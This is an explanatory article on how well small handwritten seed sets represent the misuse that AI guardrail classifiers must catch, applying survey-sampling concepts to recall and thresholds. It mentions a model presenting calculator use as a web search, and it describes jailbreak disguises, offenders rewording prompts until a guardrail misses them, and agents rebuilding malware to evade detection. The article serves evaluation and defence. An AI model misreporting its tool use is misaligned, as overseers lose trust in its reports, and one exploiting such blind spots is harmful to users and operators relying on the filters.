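# How Well Small Sets of Handwritten Examples Represent the Misuse That AI Guardrails Must Catch

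## What is a seed set, and how does it shape a guardrail?

An AI guardrail is a filter that labels text going into or coming out of a language model as harmful or acceptable. It is separate from the main model's training, so a company can adjust or replace it without changing the model. Many guardrails are themselves small language models. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the technical report on one of them, describes a common arrangement in which the guardrail labels a user's request before the main model answers, and the application then allows, blocks, or logs the request, or sends it to a larger model or a human reviewer.

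Building such a filter requires examples of what it should catch, often a few dozen prompts that staff write or pick by hand. These examples are called seeds, and together they form a seed set. A seed set can be very small. Amazon's cloud service lets an operator describe a forbidden topic in up to 200 characters and add at most five sample phrases, according to AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*. Microsoft's *Custom categories* specifies a minimum of 50 examples of the unwanted content. In research, Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, started with 10 to 30 examples per task and used a language model to generate 1,000 training items from those examples and a written task description.

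The misuse that the filter later has to catch comes from strangers, in far larger numbers and in forms that the staff may never have thought of. A seed set therefore has to represent a much larger body of misuse, as a few hundred survey respondents represent an electorate. Survey statistics has precise terms for when a small group represents a larger one well and when it fails to, and most of them apply to guardrails.

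### What the scores measure

In an invented example, a chat service handles 10 million conversations a month, and 20,000 of them are attempts at misuse. Its base rate, the share of conversations that are attempts at misuse, is 20,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.2%, or one in 500.

Recall is the share of misuse that the guardrail flags. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable traffic that it wrongly flags. These rates have different denominators, which matters a great deal when misuse is rare. Suppose 20,000 of 10 million monthly conversations are attempts at misuse. A guardrail with 90% recall would catch 18,000 of them. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would also flag 99,800 harmless conversations, about five times the number of misuse attempts. An operator that wants to keep its users will push the false positive rate well below 1% and accept whatever recall that allows.

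Most guardrails give each text a score, and the application treats the text as harmful if its score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also flags more harmless text. In the tests in *SelfGuard* (2026), a jailbreak detector with its threshold at 0.30 caught every harmful input, but only 75% of what it flagged was harmful. At 0.40, it caught 98% of harmful inputs, and 88% of what it flagged was harmful. So recall, the share of harmful inputs a guardrail catches, means little without the threshold and false positive rate that went with it. Many developers leave the threshold at 0.5, which is often a poor choice. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guardrails in Southeast Asian languages, found that two well-known guardrails, ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard, best balanced misses and false alarms at thresholds near 0.1.

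Some users also disguise harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt built to get around a model's safety measures, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as role play, claiming authority or encoding the text. Examples therefore have to vary both in what the user wants and in how the user asks for it, because a set that covers every kind of harm can still include few kinds of disguise.

### From a written policy to a working filter

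The work starts with a policy, which defines what counts as harmful. It has to describe both harmful and legitimate requests, because the two share so much vocabulary. HaloGuard's entry on arson lists "accelerant" among the words that arsonists and fire investigators both use, and names forensic work as a related legitimate use that the filter must not block. The whole policy has 2,940 subcategories.

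*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Apple created and used seeds. Domain experts drew up a taxonomy of risks. Red-teamers, people who attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, then wrote seed examples for its categories, with particular attention to borderline cases. A language model generated more queries from these seeds. In one prompt, the team showed the model two seeds, one that only hints at despair and one that mentions suicide outright, and asked for a single new music request involving self-harm. In other prompts, they had the model list related concepts, fit them into realistic requests, and vary the style and tone. The team also drew on queries from public datasets, and ended with 1 million generated queries, half safe and half unsafe.

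Generated queries are sometimes mislabeled, so Ilin and colleagues cleaned the data. One method used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The team kept a generated query only if its similarity to a small set of real examples was at least 0.60. In another check, several language models judged each query, and the team dropped those whose label the majority confidently rejected. The guardrail was a classifier with 300 million parameters, small enough to run quickly.

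The similarity check removes nonsense, but it would also remove a realistic attack of a kind missing from the real examples. A small reference set can therefore limit what a very large training set contains. The procedure does not guarantee that generated variations ever get far beyond their seeds, so experiments would have to test whether they do. Readers of the paper also cannot judge how broad the seeds were, because Ilin and colleagues do not state how many the red-teamers wrote and give the number of risk categories only as "X".

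Instead of training a guardrail, an operator can give a general model the policy along with the text to judge. The model in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, for example, takes the developer's policy and the content as input, reasons step by step, and returns a decision. Seeds can go into such a prompt as worked cases, though space is limited. The experiments in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) used ten labelled posts for each of nine kinds of unsafe content, plus ten safe ones. That was too much for the open-weight models to take in at once, so the experimenters had to split the job into three calls.

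The builder chooses the threshold last, after running the guardrail on held-out data (examples kept back from training). A common method uses only harmless text. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula. Let s(x) be the guardrail's score for prompt x, C a set of harmless prompts, and α the false positive rate that the operator will tolerate. The threshold is the (1 − α) quantile of s(x) over C. With 200 harmless prompts and α = 5%, only ten of them score above the threshold. Recall is then the share of misuse that scores above it.

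### One set of examples in four places

Seeds, or texts written the same way, can be used in this process as training data, as examples in a prompt, as data for setting the threshold, and as the test set. What makes a set good depends on its use. A lopsided training set may be fine, since a classifier probably learns more from a rare and difficult case than from the hundredth variant of a common one. A test set, however, has to resemble real traffic, because it is meant to predict how the guardrail will perform on that traffic. A team with only forty examples and little time will be tempted to use them, or more like them, for all four purposes.

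Suppose every seed about fraud is a polite, complete English sentence. The generated variations keep that style, and the guardrail learns it. If the team uses similar sentences to check its threshold, it will choose one that they easily exceed. The guardrail will then score very well on a test made up of more such sentences. The process can't reveal whether the guardrail would miss a scammer who types half a line of Tagalog slang, because no message like that was used in training, setting the threshold or testing.

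There is good evidence that drawing training and test items from the same sources inflates scores. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, and measured them by AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The AUC was 0.996 when the test items came from the same datasets as the training items, but 0.912 when Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time and tested on that. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. This is partly because many of the datasets are wholly malicious or wholly harmless, so a classifier can predict an item's label from its source, and a separate classifier could identify the source 96.6% of the time. Forty prompts written by one small team in one week probably share an even more distinctive style than the prompts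 in these large public datasets, though Fomin did not test that.

HaloGuard's builders put a prompt, its harmless counterpart, its disguised versions and all its translations either all in the training data or all in the test data. Otherwise, they argue, the guardrail could score well by recognising a topic from its training data, so keeping only the exact test prompts out of training is not enough.

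Even a fresh set of generated test items can be too easy. Mazza and Levi used two test sets for each of their four tasks. A model generated one set from new seeds and a person checked it, while people curated the other. On two of the tasks, a privacy rule and the detection of health advice, all ten models scored higher on the generated set. GPT-4.1 got 97% of the generated privacy cases right and 82% of the human-curated ones. Seven of the ten models had no training on Mazza and Levi's data, so familiarity with the generator's style cannot fully explain the gap, and the generated cases were easier. On the other two tasks, neither set consistently produced higher scores.

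The harmless examples are also a sample, and they can mislead just as badly. Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on tidy prompts from a curated public collection. With Llama-2 as the underlying model, the rate was 24% and 20% on two collections of prompts from real chatbot users. On the invented service, an increase from 5% to 20% would add about 1.5 million false alarms a month. Harmless examples also affect how much misuse gets through. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), adding examples generated from a written list of harmless topics improved resistance to jailbreaks by more than 40%, probably because the thresholds depend on how well the classifier recognises harmless queries.

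Developers can keep the roles apart. At JPMorgan, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, used 250 to 500 harmless queries from each application's logs as seeds and had a model generate the unsafe ones. They tested only on real queries with human labels, including one set of 467 safe and 114 unsafe queries. This approach requires existing traffic and people to label it, which a new product does not have.

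### Seeds as a survey sample

A town library wants to know how many of the town's adults would visit if it opened on Sundays. These adults are the target population, the full group the library wants to make a claim about. The librarian has no list of them, so the librarian uses the register of library members instead. That register is the sampling frame, the source from which the librarian can draw names. The librarian draws 400 members by lottery. This is a probability sample of the members because each has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Knowing these chances lets the librarian calculate how far the sample's answer is likely to be from the true answer for all members.

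But adults who never joined cannot be selected, and some of them may have stayed away because the library is closed on their only free day. The register also includes a few people who have moved to another town and should not count. Both problems are coverage error, which occurs when the frame omits part of the target population or includes anything outside it. Drawing 4,000 names instead of 400 would make the answer about members more precise but would not change the coverage error.

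Suppose the librarian instead ignores the register and asks whichever forty regulars come to mind. Nobody knows what chance any given adult had of being chosen. The librarian may know the town well, and the forty may be an excellent choice, but nobody can tell that from their answers.

The target population for a seed set is every attempt at misuse on a given service over a given period. No list of those attempts exists, and most seed sets are drawn from roughly what their writers know, remember and can imagine. Microsoft advises its customers to supply examples as varied as the texts the filter will meet in actual use. This is sound advice, but its page offers no way to check whether they have done so. Ilin and colleagues appear to have run into coverage error. Their classifier scored well below the best earlier result on a test set from OpenAI, and they suspect that the set contains kinds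 of harm their training data did not sufficiently cover. The size of such an error depends on how much is missing and how different it is from what the examples cover.

The operator of the invented chat service tuned its guardrail on 40 handwritten examples of five kinds of harm. Its staff then wrote 40 more in the same way, and the guardrail caught 38 of them, a recall of 95%. If that rate held for the month's 20,000 attempts at misuse, the guardrail would catch 19,000 and miss 1,000. But the staff didn't sample the 40 test prompts from those attempts, so the guardrail's recall on the attempts may not be 95%.

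## What population of misuse should the seeds represent?

The operator of the invented chat service would like to say that its guardrail catches 95% of misuse. Even if the staff's test prompts perfectly resembled real misuse, this claim would be incomplete, because "misuse" can refer to requests, conversations, people or amounts of harm, and the same guardrail can have very different recall on each.

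### Different ways to count one month of misuse

So far, an attempt has meant a conversation in which someone tries to misuse the service. But one user who wants a phishing email might make six requests across two conversations, asking for it once, rewording the request four times after a refusal, and then trying again in a new conversation.

The choice of unit matters most when a few people make many of the attempts. Suppose 5,000 accounts made the month's 20,000 attempts, and 4,900 of them made two attempts each while the other 100 made 102 each. Those 100 are 2% of the accounts but made 51% of the attempts. About half of a random sample of 40 attempts would come from these 100 accounts, so the sample would heavily reflect how a few people write. A random sample of 40 accounts would probably include at most one of the 100.

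Recall also depends on whether one counts attempts or accounts. Suppose the service blocks whatever the guardrail flags, and the guardrail has a 95% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others. Then about 88% of the accounts would get nothing through, but nearly all of the 100 persistent accounts would succeed at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since repeating the same sentence usually gets the same result and rewording it after each refusal may succeed more often than independent attempts would, but catching 95% of attempts still would not mean stopping 95% of offenders.

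An operator might instead care only about attempts that would succeed without the guardrail. Suppose the main model would refuse 16,000 of the 20,000 anyway, so the guardrail makes a difference only to the other 4,000. With an overall recall of 95%, the guardrail's recall on those 4,000 could be anywhere from 75%, if they include all 1,000 of its misses, to 100%, if they include none. Recall can't be measured on attempts that succeed on the live service instead, because those have all got past the guardrail and recall on them is zero by definition.

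Finally, attempts differ in how much harm they could do. Let w be the harm an attempt would cause if it got through, and let c be 1 if the guardrail catches it and 0 if not. Recall by harm is the sum of w × c over all attempts, divided by the sum of w. When every w is 1, this is ordinary recall. Suppose 19,600 of the month's attempts are fairly minor, such as requests for insults, and 400 are serious, such as plans to defraud thousands of people. Each minor attempt counts as one unit of harm and each serious one as 100.

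| | Attempts | Caught | Recall by count | Total harm | Harm caught | Recall by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 19,600 | 18,900 | 96% | 19,600 | 18,900 | 96% |
| Serious | 400 | 100 | 25% | 40,000 | 10,000 | 25% |
| All | 20,000 | 19,000 | 95% | 59,600 | 28,900 | 48% |

The guardrail catches 95% of the attempts but less than half of the harm. The share of harm caught depends heavily on the weights, which are a matter of judgment. It would be 84% if a serious attempt counted as 10 units, and 28% if it counted as 1,000. Operators can avoid much of the disagreement over weights by separately reporting recall on serious attempts, which is 25% whatever the weight. They then have to decide only which attempts are serious.

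A seed set should not simply mirror how often each kind of misuse occurs. Given the same numbers, a random sample of 40 attempts would contain fewer than one serious attempt on average, and about 45% of such samples would contain none. A training set therefore needs a higher proportion of serious examples than real misuse contains. A test set can also include extra serious examples, as long as the operator measures recall within each stratum (one of the non-overlapping groups that make up a population) and weights each result by the stratum's real size.

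### Misuse that a company has detected

To choose seeds on any of these bases, an operator needs to know something about actual misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is one of the more detailed public sources. It describes operations that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: hacking, fraud, surveillance, influence campaigns, biological misuse, conventional weapons development, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs to copy its abilities.

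In one of these operations, a person linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. In another, a group that Anthropic connects to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data. Few people writing forty seeds would think of either, so the cases are a valuable source of ideas.

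The seven areas are much less useful as a guide to proportions. Anthropic could include only operations it had detected, and from those it chose the most notable and novel cases, which it says "aren't typical misuse". Readers can't tell from them whether scams are more common than surveillance, for example, or what share of either Anthropic detects.

Companies are also more likely to catch careless offenders than careful ones. Suppose there are 100 careful and 100 careless operations, and a company finds 10 of the careful ones and 90 of the careless ones. Careful operations are half of the total but only a tenth of the known cases. If the company used the known cases as seeds, its guardrail would mostly learn to recognise offenders it already catches. Cases discovered another way, such as through a tip from another company, are probably better seeds, because the existing filters may have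 missed them.

The absence of a case is hard to interpret for the same reason. Apart from one instance of distillation, none of the misuse involved Claude Fable or Mythos-class models, Anthropic's most capable. Stronger safeguards may have kept offenders away, and Anthropic says the safeguards on Mythos greatly reduce its ability to do harmful cyber tasks. But offenders may also have stayed with cheaper models they had already built tools around, or their misuse of the newer models may have gone unnoticed.

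Such cases are also hard to turn into seeds because Anthropic counts operations, while a guardrail usually labels one request at a time. In one intrusion, the attacker used Claude to understand a software company's programming interfaces and build tools for exporting data in bulk. Ordinary developers ask for the same kind of help every day. Many of the requests in that operation might look acceptable on their own, so a set of single prompts labelled harmful or acceptable would represent the operation poorly, however carefully written.

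Anthropic also tries to judge what it calls uplift, meaning how much more harm an offender could do with AI than without it, in speed, scale and depth. The weight w should measure something close to this. A request for information that anyone can find in a minute should get a low weight even if the topic is alarming. But Anthropic judges uplift for whole operations, so an operator would still have to decide how much of it to assign to each request.

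### Hard cases and ordinary traffic

A company that runs a chatbot can also draw examples from its own traffic. OpenAI describes two tests that do this in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. Both measure how often the main model's responses break OpenAI's policies with the separate safeguards turned off, so they don't measure a guardrail's recall. They do show how much a result depends on which conversations go into the test.

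The first test uses deliberately challenging prompts. OpenAI's models had come close to perfect scores on an earlier, easier test, so OpenAI built this one around conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 failed to give an acceptable response to 17.8% of the challenging harassment prompts. OpenAI warns that such error rates do not represent average traffic.

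In the second test, OpenAI used prompts broadly representative of recent ChatGPT traffic and estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's responses would break the harassment policy. The failure rate on challenging prompts is more than 300 times higher. Both figures can be right because the challenging prompts come from difficult conversations about harassment, while most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with it.

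Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain how OpenAI builds the representative test. They draw user messages at random, with equal probability, from recent conversations with an existing model. They delete everything after each chosen message and have the new model write the next response. Another model then checks that response for each kind of bad behaviour. After release, they run the same checks on real conversations with the new model to see how accurate the forecast was.

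This is close to a probability sample, but only of the traffic in the sampling frame. Williams and colleagues sample conversations only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They exclude temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and everything sent through the API, the interface that programs use to reach a model. These limits are reasonable, and several protect privacy, but someone planning a crime has good reason to choose a temporary chat or opt out of data use, and automated operations will often run through an API. In Anthropic's account of the ShinyHunters cases, one attacker worked for about three weeks with an API key stolen from a victim. The frame therefore has a coverage error that probably affects serious misuse most.

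Even within the frame, random sampling finds few rare events. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its method at about one case in 200,000 messages and recommends red-teaming and targeted tests for anything rarer. On the invented service, the 400 serious attempts are one in 25,000 conversations. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 200 attempts at misuse, of which about four would be serious. Labeling that sample would take a lot of work and yield far too few serious cases to measure recall on them.

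The forecasts are still informative about the direction of change, though weaker on exact rates. Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of bad behaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The representative test correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, while the challenging prompts did so in 7 of 13, little better than chance. For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's did about as well overall as the forecast. The worst forecast was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which the researchers predicted would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 turns and later measured at 35.2.

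The published rates are difficult to compare over time. OpenAI first tried the representative test in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), where it estimated that 99.9534% of responses would not break the harassment policy. That leaves about 47 violations per 100,000 responses, compared with 56 for GPT-5.5 and only 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). However, OpenAI had substantially changed its method before making the Sol estimate. When it tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with the new method, it found no significant difference between them in harassment. Most of the apparent drop therefore probably comes from the new method or from different traffic.

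The two designs can also show different changes between models. On the challenging prompts, OpenAI found the GPT-5.6 models similar to earlier ones except on gore. On representative traffic, the significant changes were in other categories. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and disallowed responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI did not correct for testing many categories at once, so chance may explain part of this. Even so, a developer who looked at only one of the tests would have investigated different problems depending on which test it was.

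OpenAI does not appear to have made the representative test a regular part of its reports on disallowed content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, keeps the challenging prompts but has no representative test of ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI did simulate Astra's use on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own employees, but to look for misaligned behaviour by the model itself. In October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also used challenging prompts and no representative ones in their sections on safe responses. Readers of those sections can compare models on hard cases, but can't tell how often the failures would occur in ordinary use.

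An operator could easily adapt the representative design to a guardrail. A filter that labels users' requests doesn't need a new response from the main model, so the operator can run it directly on a random sample of past requests. Finding out which of those requests really were misuse takes more work. At a base rate of 0.2%, someone would have to check about 20,000 conversations to find 40 attempts. Estimating how much misuse a guardrail lets through therefore requires more efficient ways to search. OpenAI's rates can't substitute for them because they measure only bad responses. A rate of 56 bad responses per 100,000 could mean that users made 56 bad requests and the model complied with all of them, or that they made 5,600 and it complied with 1%.

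### User reports, public logs and red teams

Operators who have little traffic, or who lack permission to study it, can turn to user reports, which are easy to collect and come from real use. OpenAI tests its models' accuracy on conversations that users have flagged for factual errors, which it describes as especially error-prone rather than representative of traffic. Reports probably work less well for misuse. Users have a reason to report a false answer, but not a working phishing email they requested, and the person who receives that email may never learn that a chatbot wrote it. Reports are therefore more likely to cover harm to the user, such as unrequested sexual content, than harm the user intended.

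Public chat logs include conversations that nobody found worth reporting. The best-known example is WildChat, which gave people free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish their conversations. When OpenAI repeated its simulation with 100,000 WildChat conversations in place of its own recent traffic, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. This result is useful to outsiders with no access to private data, but it concerns many kinds of model misbehaviour in mostly ordinary conversations. Anyone planning a serious crime would have good reason to avoid a service that publishes what they type. The logs also predate most of the automated operations that Anthropic describes.

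A red team can invent attacks that no offender has tried, so it can find weaknesses that appear in no log or report. It can also spend a week on a kind of harm that occurs once in ten million conversations. But it misses much of the common misuse, as well as anything its members lack the language, background or patience to attempt. Its results also don't show how often people will use the attacks it tries.

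The way a red team collects its examples can also distort comparisons between models. For one test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI assembled jailbreaks from attacker models instructed to break past GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer of these requests than Astra, which OpenAI says is expected because the prompts were designed to beat earlier models. A guardrail team faces the same problem if it builds a test from the prompts that got past its last version. The new version will very likely do better on them, even if offenders can find just as many new ways around it. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half of the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to create training data.

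### When offenders respond to the guardrail

People who misuse a chatbot have good reason to learn what its filter misses, whereas survey respondents rarely change their behaviour to mislead a pollster. According to Anthropic, sophisticated offenders continuously test its safeguards and try to evade detection. AI agents can make this process fast. The espionage group's agents checked whether security products had detected its malicious software and, if so, modified and rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it. Those agents were evading antivirus tools, not an AI guardrail, but offenders could use the same process to reword prompts until a guardrail misses them.

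This can reduce recall even if the guardrail doesn't change. Suppose offenders again make 20,000 attempts on the invented service the next month, but in 2,000 of them they use a new disguise that the guardrail catches only 25% of the time. If it still catches 95% of the other 18,000, its overall recall falls to 88%. If half of all attempts use the disguise, recall falls to 60%. The disguise is a blind spot, meaning a kind of misuse on which recall is far below the guardrail's measured average. Offenders tend to shift toward blind spots because they repeat what works.

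Recall can also fall for a good reason. Suppose 10,000 of the 19,000 blocked attempts never recur because the people behind them give up. The guardrail now catches 9,000 of the remaining 10,000 attempts, so its recall has dropped from 95% to 90%. But it still misses 1,000, and people are making half as many attempts. An operator who watched only recall would think the guardrail had got worse.

Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many kinds of bad behaviour varied more within the life of a single model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from OpenAI's own changes, such as new instructions to the model, rather than from users. They also estimated that, with an otherwise perfect simulation, relying on older conversations would have put their GPT-5.4 forecasts off by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Ordinary traffic thus seems stable enough for rough forecasts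 over a few months. This is weak evidence about determined offenders, who make up a tiny part of that traffic and have the strongest motive to change their behaviour.

Last month's recall predicts next month's only if offenders go on behaving in much the same way, and random sampling can't guarantee that they will. One could go further and conclude that the whole comparison with surveys fails, because if the guardrail alters the misuse it faces, the seeds have no fixed population to represent and any recall figure describes misuse that is already disappearing.

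Misuse changes over time, but the attempts people made on one service in one month are a finite set, and the guardrail caught a definite share of them. Electorates change too, yet a poll still describes voters on the days it was taken. A claim about a guardrail can be just as specific if it includes the service, the month, the guardrail's version and threshold, and whether it counts requests, conversations or users. An operator can then treat any forecast about future misuse as a separate claim and check it later, as OpenAI did when it finalized its predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results.

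Testing a guardrail against attackers who keep adapting requires no assumption about next month's mix of attempts. OpenAI tests Astra against automated attackers that read its answers and adjust their approach over several turns. An attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The result measures how hard that particular attacker has to work, so it depends on the attacker's skill, and it doesn't measure the share of real misuse that gets through. The operator of the invented service would need both figures. It would also need to measure recall again soon after every change to the guardrail, because offenders have the most reason to try something new then.

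## Why does a handpicked sample mislead, and by how much?

The staff of the invented chat service wrote 40 seeds and 40 test prompts about the same five kinds of harm. Suppose these five kinds make up 70% of the month's 20,000 attempts at misuse. The guardrail catches 95% of those attempts, the same share as in the staff's test. It catches 40% of the rest, which nobody on the staff thought to write about.

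| | Attempts | Caught | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds in the seed set | 14,000 | 13,300 | 700 | 95% |
| All other kinds | 6,000 | 2,400 | 3,600 | 40% |
| Total | 20,000 | 15,700 | 4,300 | 78.5% |

The staff expected 1,000 misses, but there were 4,300. True recall is 78.5%, which is 16.5 points below the test result.

### Sampling error and coverage error

Part of the gap between a test result and the truth can be luck, which is called sampling error. Another 40 prompts about the same five kinds might have led to 36 or 40 catches instead of 38. The typical size of this error is the standard error, which is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a share p measured on n independent prompts. Here that is √(0.95 × 0.05/40), or 3.4 percentage points. It would be 1.1 points with 400 prompts and 0.3 with 4,000.

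Coverage error comes from what the prompts leave out. Let m be the omitted share of misuse, A the recall on the covered kinds and B the recall on the omitted kinds. True recall is the average of A and B, weighted by size:

true recall = (1 − m) × A + m × B

A test that contains only covered kinds estimates A. Subtracting true recall from A gives the bias:

bias = m × (A − B)

In the example, the bias is 0.30 × (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.165, or 16.5 points. The number of prompts doesn't appear in the formula, so writing more prompts about the same five kinds doesn't reduce the bias. *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) gives the same formula for online surveys, where the omitted group is people without internet access.

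Extra prompts can do harm if they make people more confident in the wrong number. When a guardrail catches 38 of 40 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 83% to 99%. When it catches 3,800 of 4,000, the interval runs from 94.3% to 95.6%. Neither interval contains the true recall of 78.5%, but someone who saw the wider one would at least know that recall might be in the low 80s.

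Leaving a group out of a sample doesn't bias the results if the group is like everyone else. Pew Research Center (2015) compared its survey results with and without people who did not answer online, and only nine of 406 items changed by five points or more. But the effect depends on the question. Gaia, Sala and Respi (2025), in *Internet Coverage Bias in Web Surveys in Europe*, cite an American study of 542 measures. Leaving out the offline population, which was less than a tenth of the total, would have biased more than 100 of those measures by at least 5%.

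Guardrails are probably closer to the bad case. Being offline has little to do with many of the opinions pollsters ask about, but a guardrail that learned from the seeds had no examples of the omitted kinds of misuse. Its recall on those kinds is probably low, so the error will usually make the guardrail look better than it is.

Covering more kinds of misuse does not always reduce the bias. Gaia and colleagues note an argument that as the offline population shrinks, it becomes less like the rest of the population. Similarly, the misuse a sample omits could become less like the rest as its share shrinks. If the omitted share fell from 30% to 20%, but recall on the omitted misuse fell from 40% to 12.5%, the bias would still be 16.5 points.

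### How much forty handpicked prompts are worth

The coverage formula treats each kind of misuse as either in the test or not, but a team may write many prompts about a rare kind and only a few about a common one. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) derived an identity that holds however the sample was chosen.

For each of the N attempts in the population, let G be 1 if the guardrail catches it and 0 if not. Let S be 1 if the attempt is in the sample and 0 if not. The sampled fraction f is the mean of S over all N attempts. Recall in the sample is then mean(S × G)/f, and true recall is mean(G), so

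error = mean(S × G)/f − mean(G) = [mean(S × G) − mean(S) × mean(G)]/f

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of S and G. A covariance equals the correlation ρ between two variables times their standard deviations, which measure how much each one varies. Call the standard deviation of G σ. Since S is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Substituting these and dividing by f gives Meng's identity:

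error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The correlation ρ measures the quality of the sample. It is positive if attempts that the guardrail catches are more likely to be in the sample than those it misses. The square root depends only on the fraction sampled, and σ measures how much the attempts differ from one another. The identity is algebraic, so it holds no matter how the sample was chosen. But the sample must be part of the population, so applying the identity to handwritten prompts means treating each one as a stand-in for a real attempt of the same kind.

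With 40 prompts and 20,000 attempts, f is 0.002 and the square root is 22.3. Since true recall is 78.5%, σ is √(0.785 × 0.215), or 0.411. An error of 0.165 therefore implies a correlation ρ of 0.018, which is large for a sample this small. Because 19,960 of the 20,000 attempts are outside the sample, being in it can't correlate strongly with whether the guardrail catches an attempt. Even if the staff had chosen only attempts that the guardrail catches, ρ would have been just 0.023.

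A more intuitive measure is the effective sample size, the number of simple random draws that would give the same accuracy. The average squared error of a random sample of k attempts is about σ²/k. Setting this equal to the squared error of the handpicked sample and solving for k gives

k = σ²/error² = 0.169/0.0272 ≈ 6

So the 40 test prompts are about as informative as six attempts drawn at random, which makes them a poor basis for any claim about recall.

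Writing more prompts of the same kinds barely helps. Including both sampling error and bias, 40 prompts are as accurate as 5.9 random draws, and 4,000 are as accurate as 6.2. Replacing five of the original 40 with prompts about a missing kind of misuse would help far more. Suppose that kind makes up 10% of misuse and the guardrail catches 40% of it. The expected test result would fall to 88%, the bias would shrink to 9.6 points, and the 40 prompts would be as accurate as about 15 random draws.

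Meng's own example is the 2016 US presidential election. Using a large online survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and reporting that intention. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. The usual formula would give those answers a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points, but the real margin would be about five.

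Meng also showed that the error is ρ × √(N − 1) times the standard error of a random sample of the same size. This multiple is about 76 for the election and 2.5 for the 40 prompts. Small samples are no less biased, but their wide margins of error give some protection against a biased result. A team that reports "95%" without a margin of error loses that protection.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, since S is 1 for everything in it. The staff can't tell from their 40 results whether the bias was 16 points or zero. They need information from outside the sample, such as a random check of real traffic.

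### Very large surveys that were wrong about vaccination

Researchers seldom learn the true answer to a survey question, but they did for Covid vaccination in the United States because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared three surveys with the CDC's count of adults who had received at least one dose.

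| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its 95% confidence interval contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the intervals of the two large surveys almost always missed it. In April 2021, a week of Delphi–Facebook responses was only as informative as a random sample of fewer than ten people, and the 40 test prompts were equivalent to a random sample of about the same size.

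The surveys differed mainly in how they recruited people. Delphi–Facebook invited active Facebook users. The Census Bureau contacted only households for which it had a mobile number or email address, about 81% of those on its list. Ipsos recruited by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who were offline. In one wave, these people were only 21 of the 995 respondents, but leaving them out would have raised the vaccination estimate by half a percentage point.

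Later studies found similar errors in other countries. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2024) reports that in India, a Facebook-based survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for a designed survey of 2,700. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) examined 34 German surveys and found a median error of 9.8 points. Twenty-four of the surveys were significantly too high and five were significantly too low.

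Small surveys can be inaccurate too. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the CDC's figure. Bethlehem reports that in the 2006 Dutch election, three polls of 1,000 to 2,500 members of online panels, which people had joined on their own initiative, were off by an average of 1.3 to 2.0 seats per party. A probability sample of 2,600 people was off by 0.4. The interviewers for that survey also met people face to face, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

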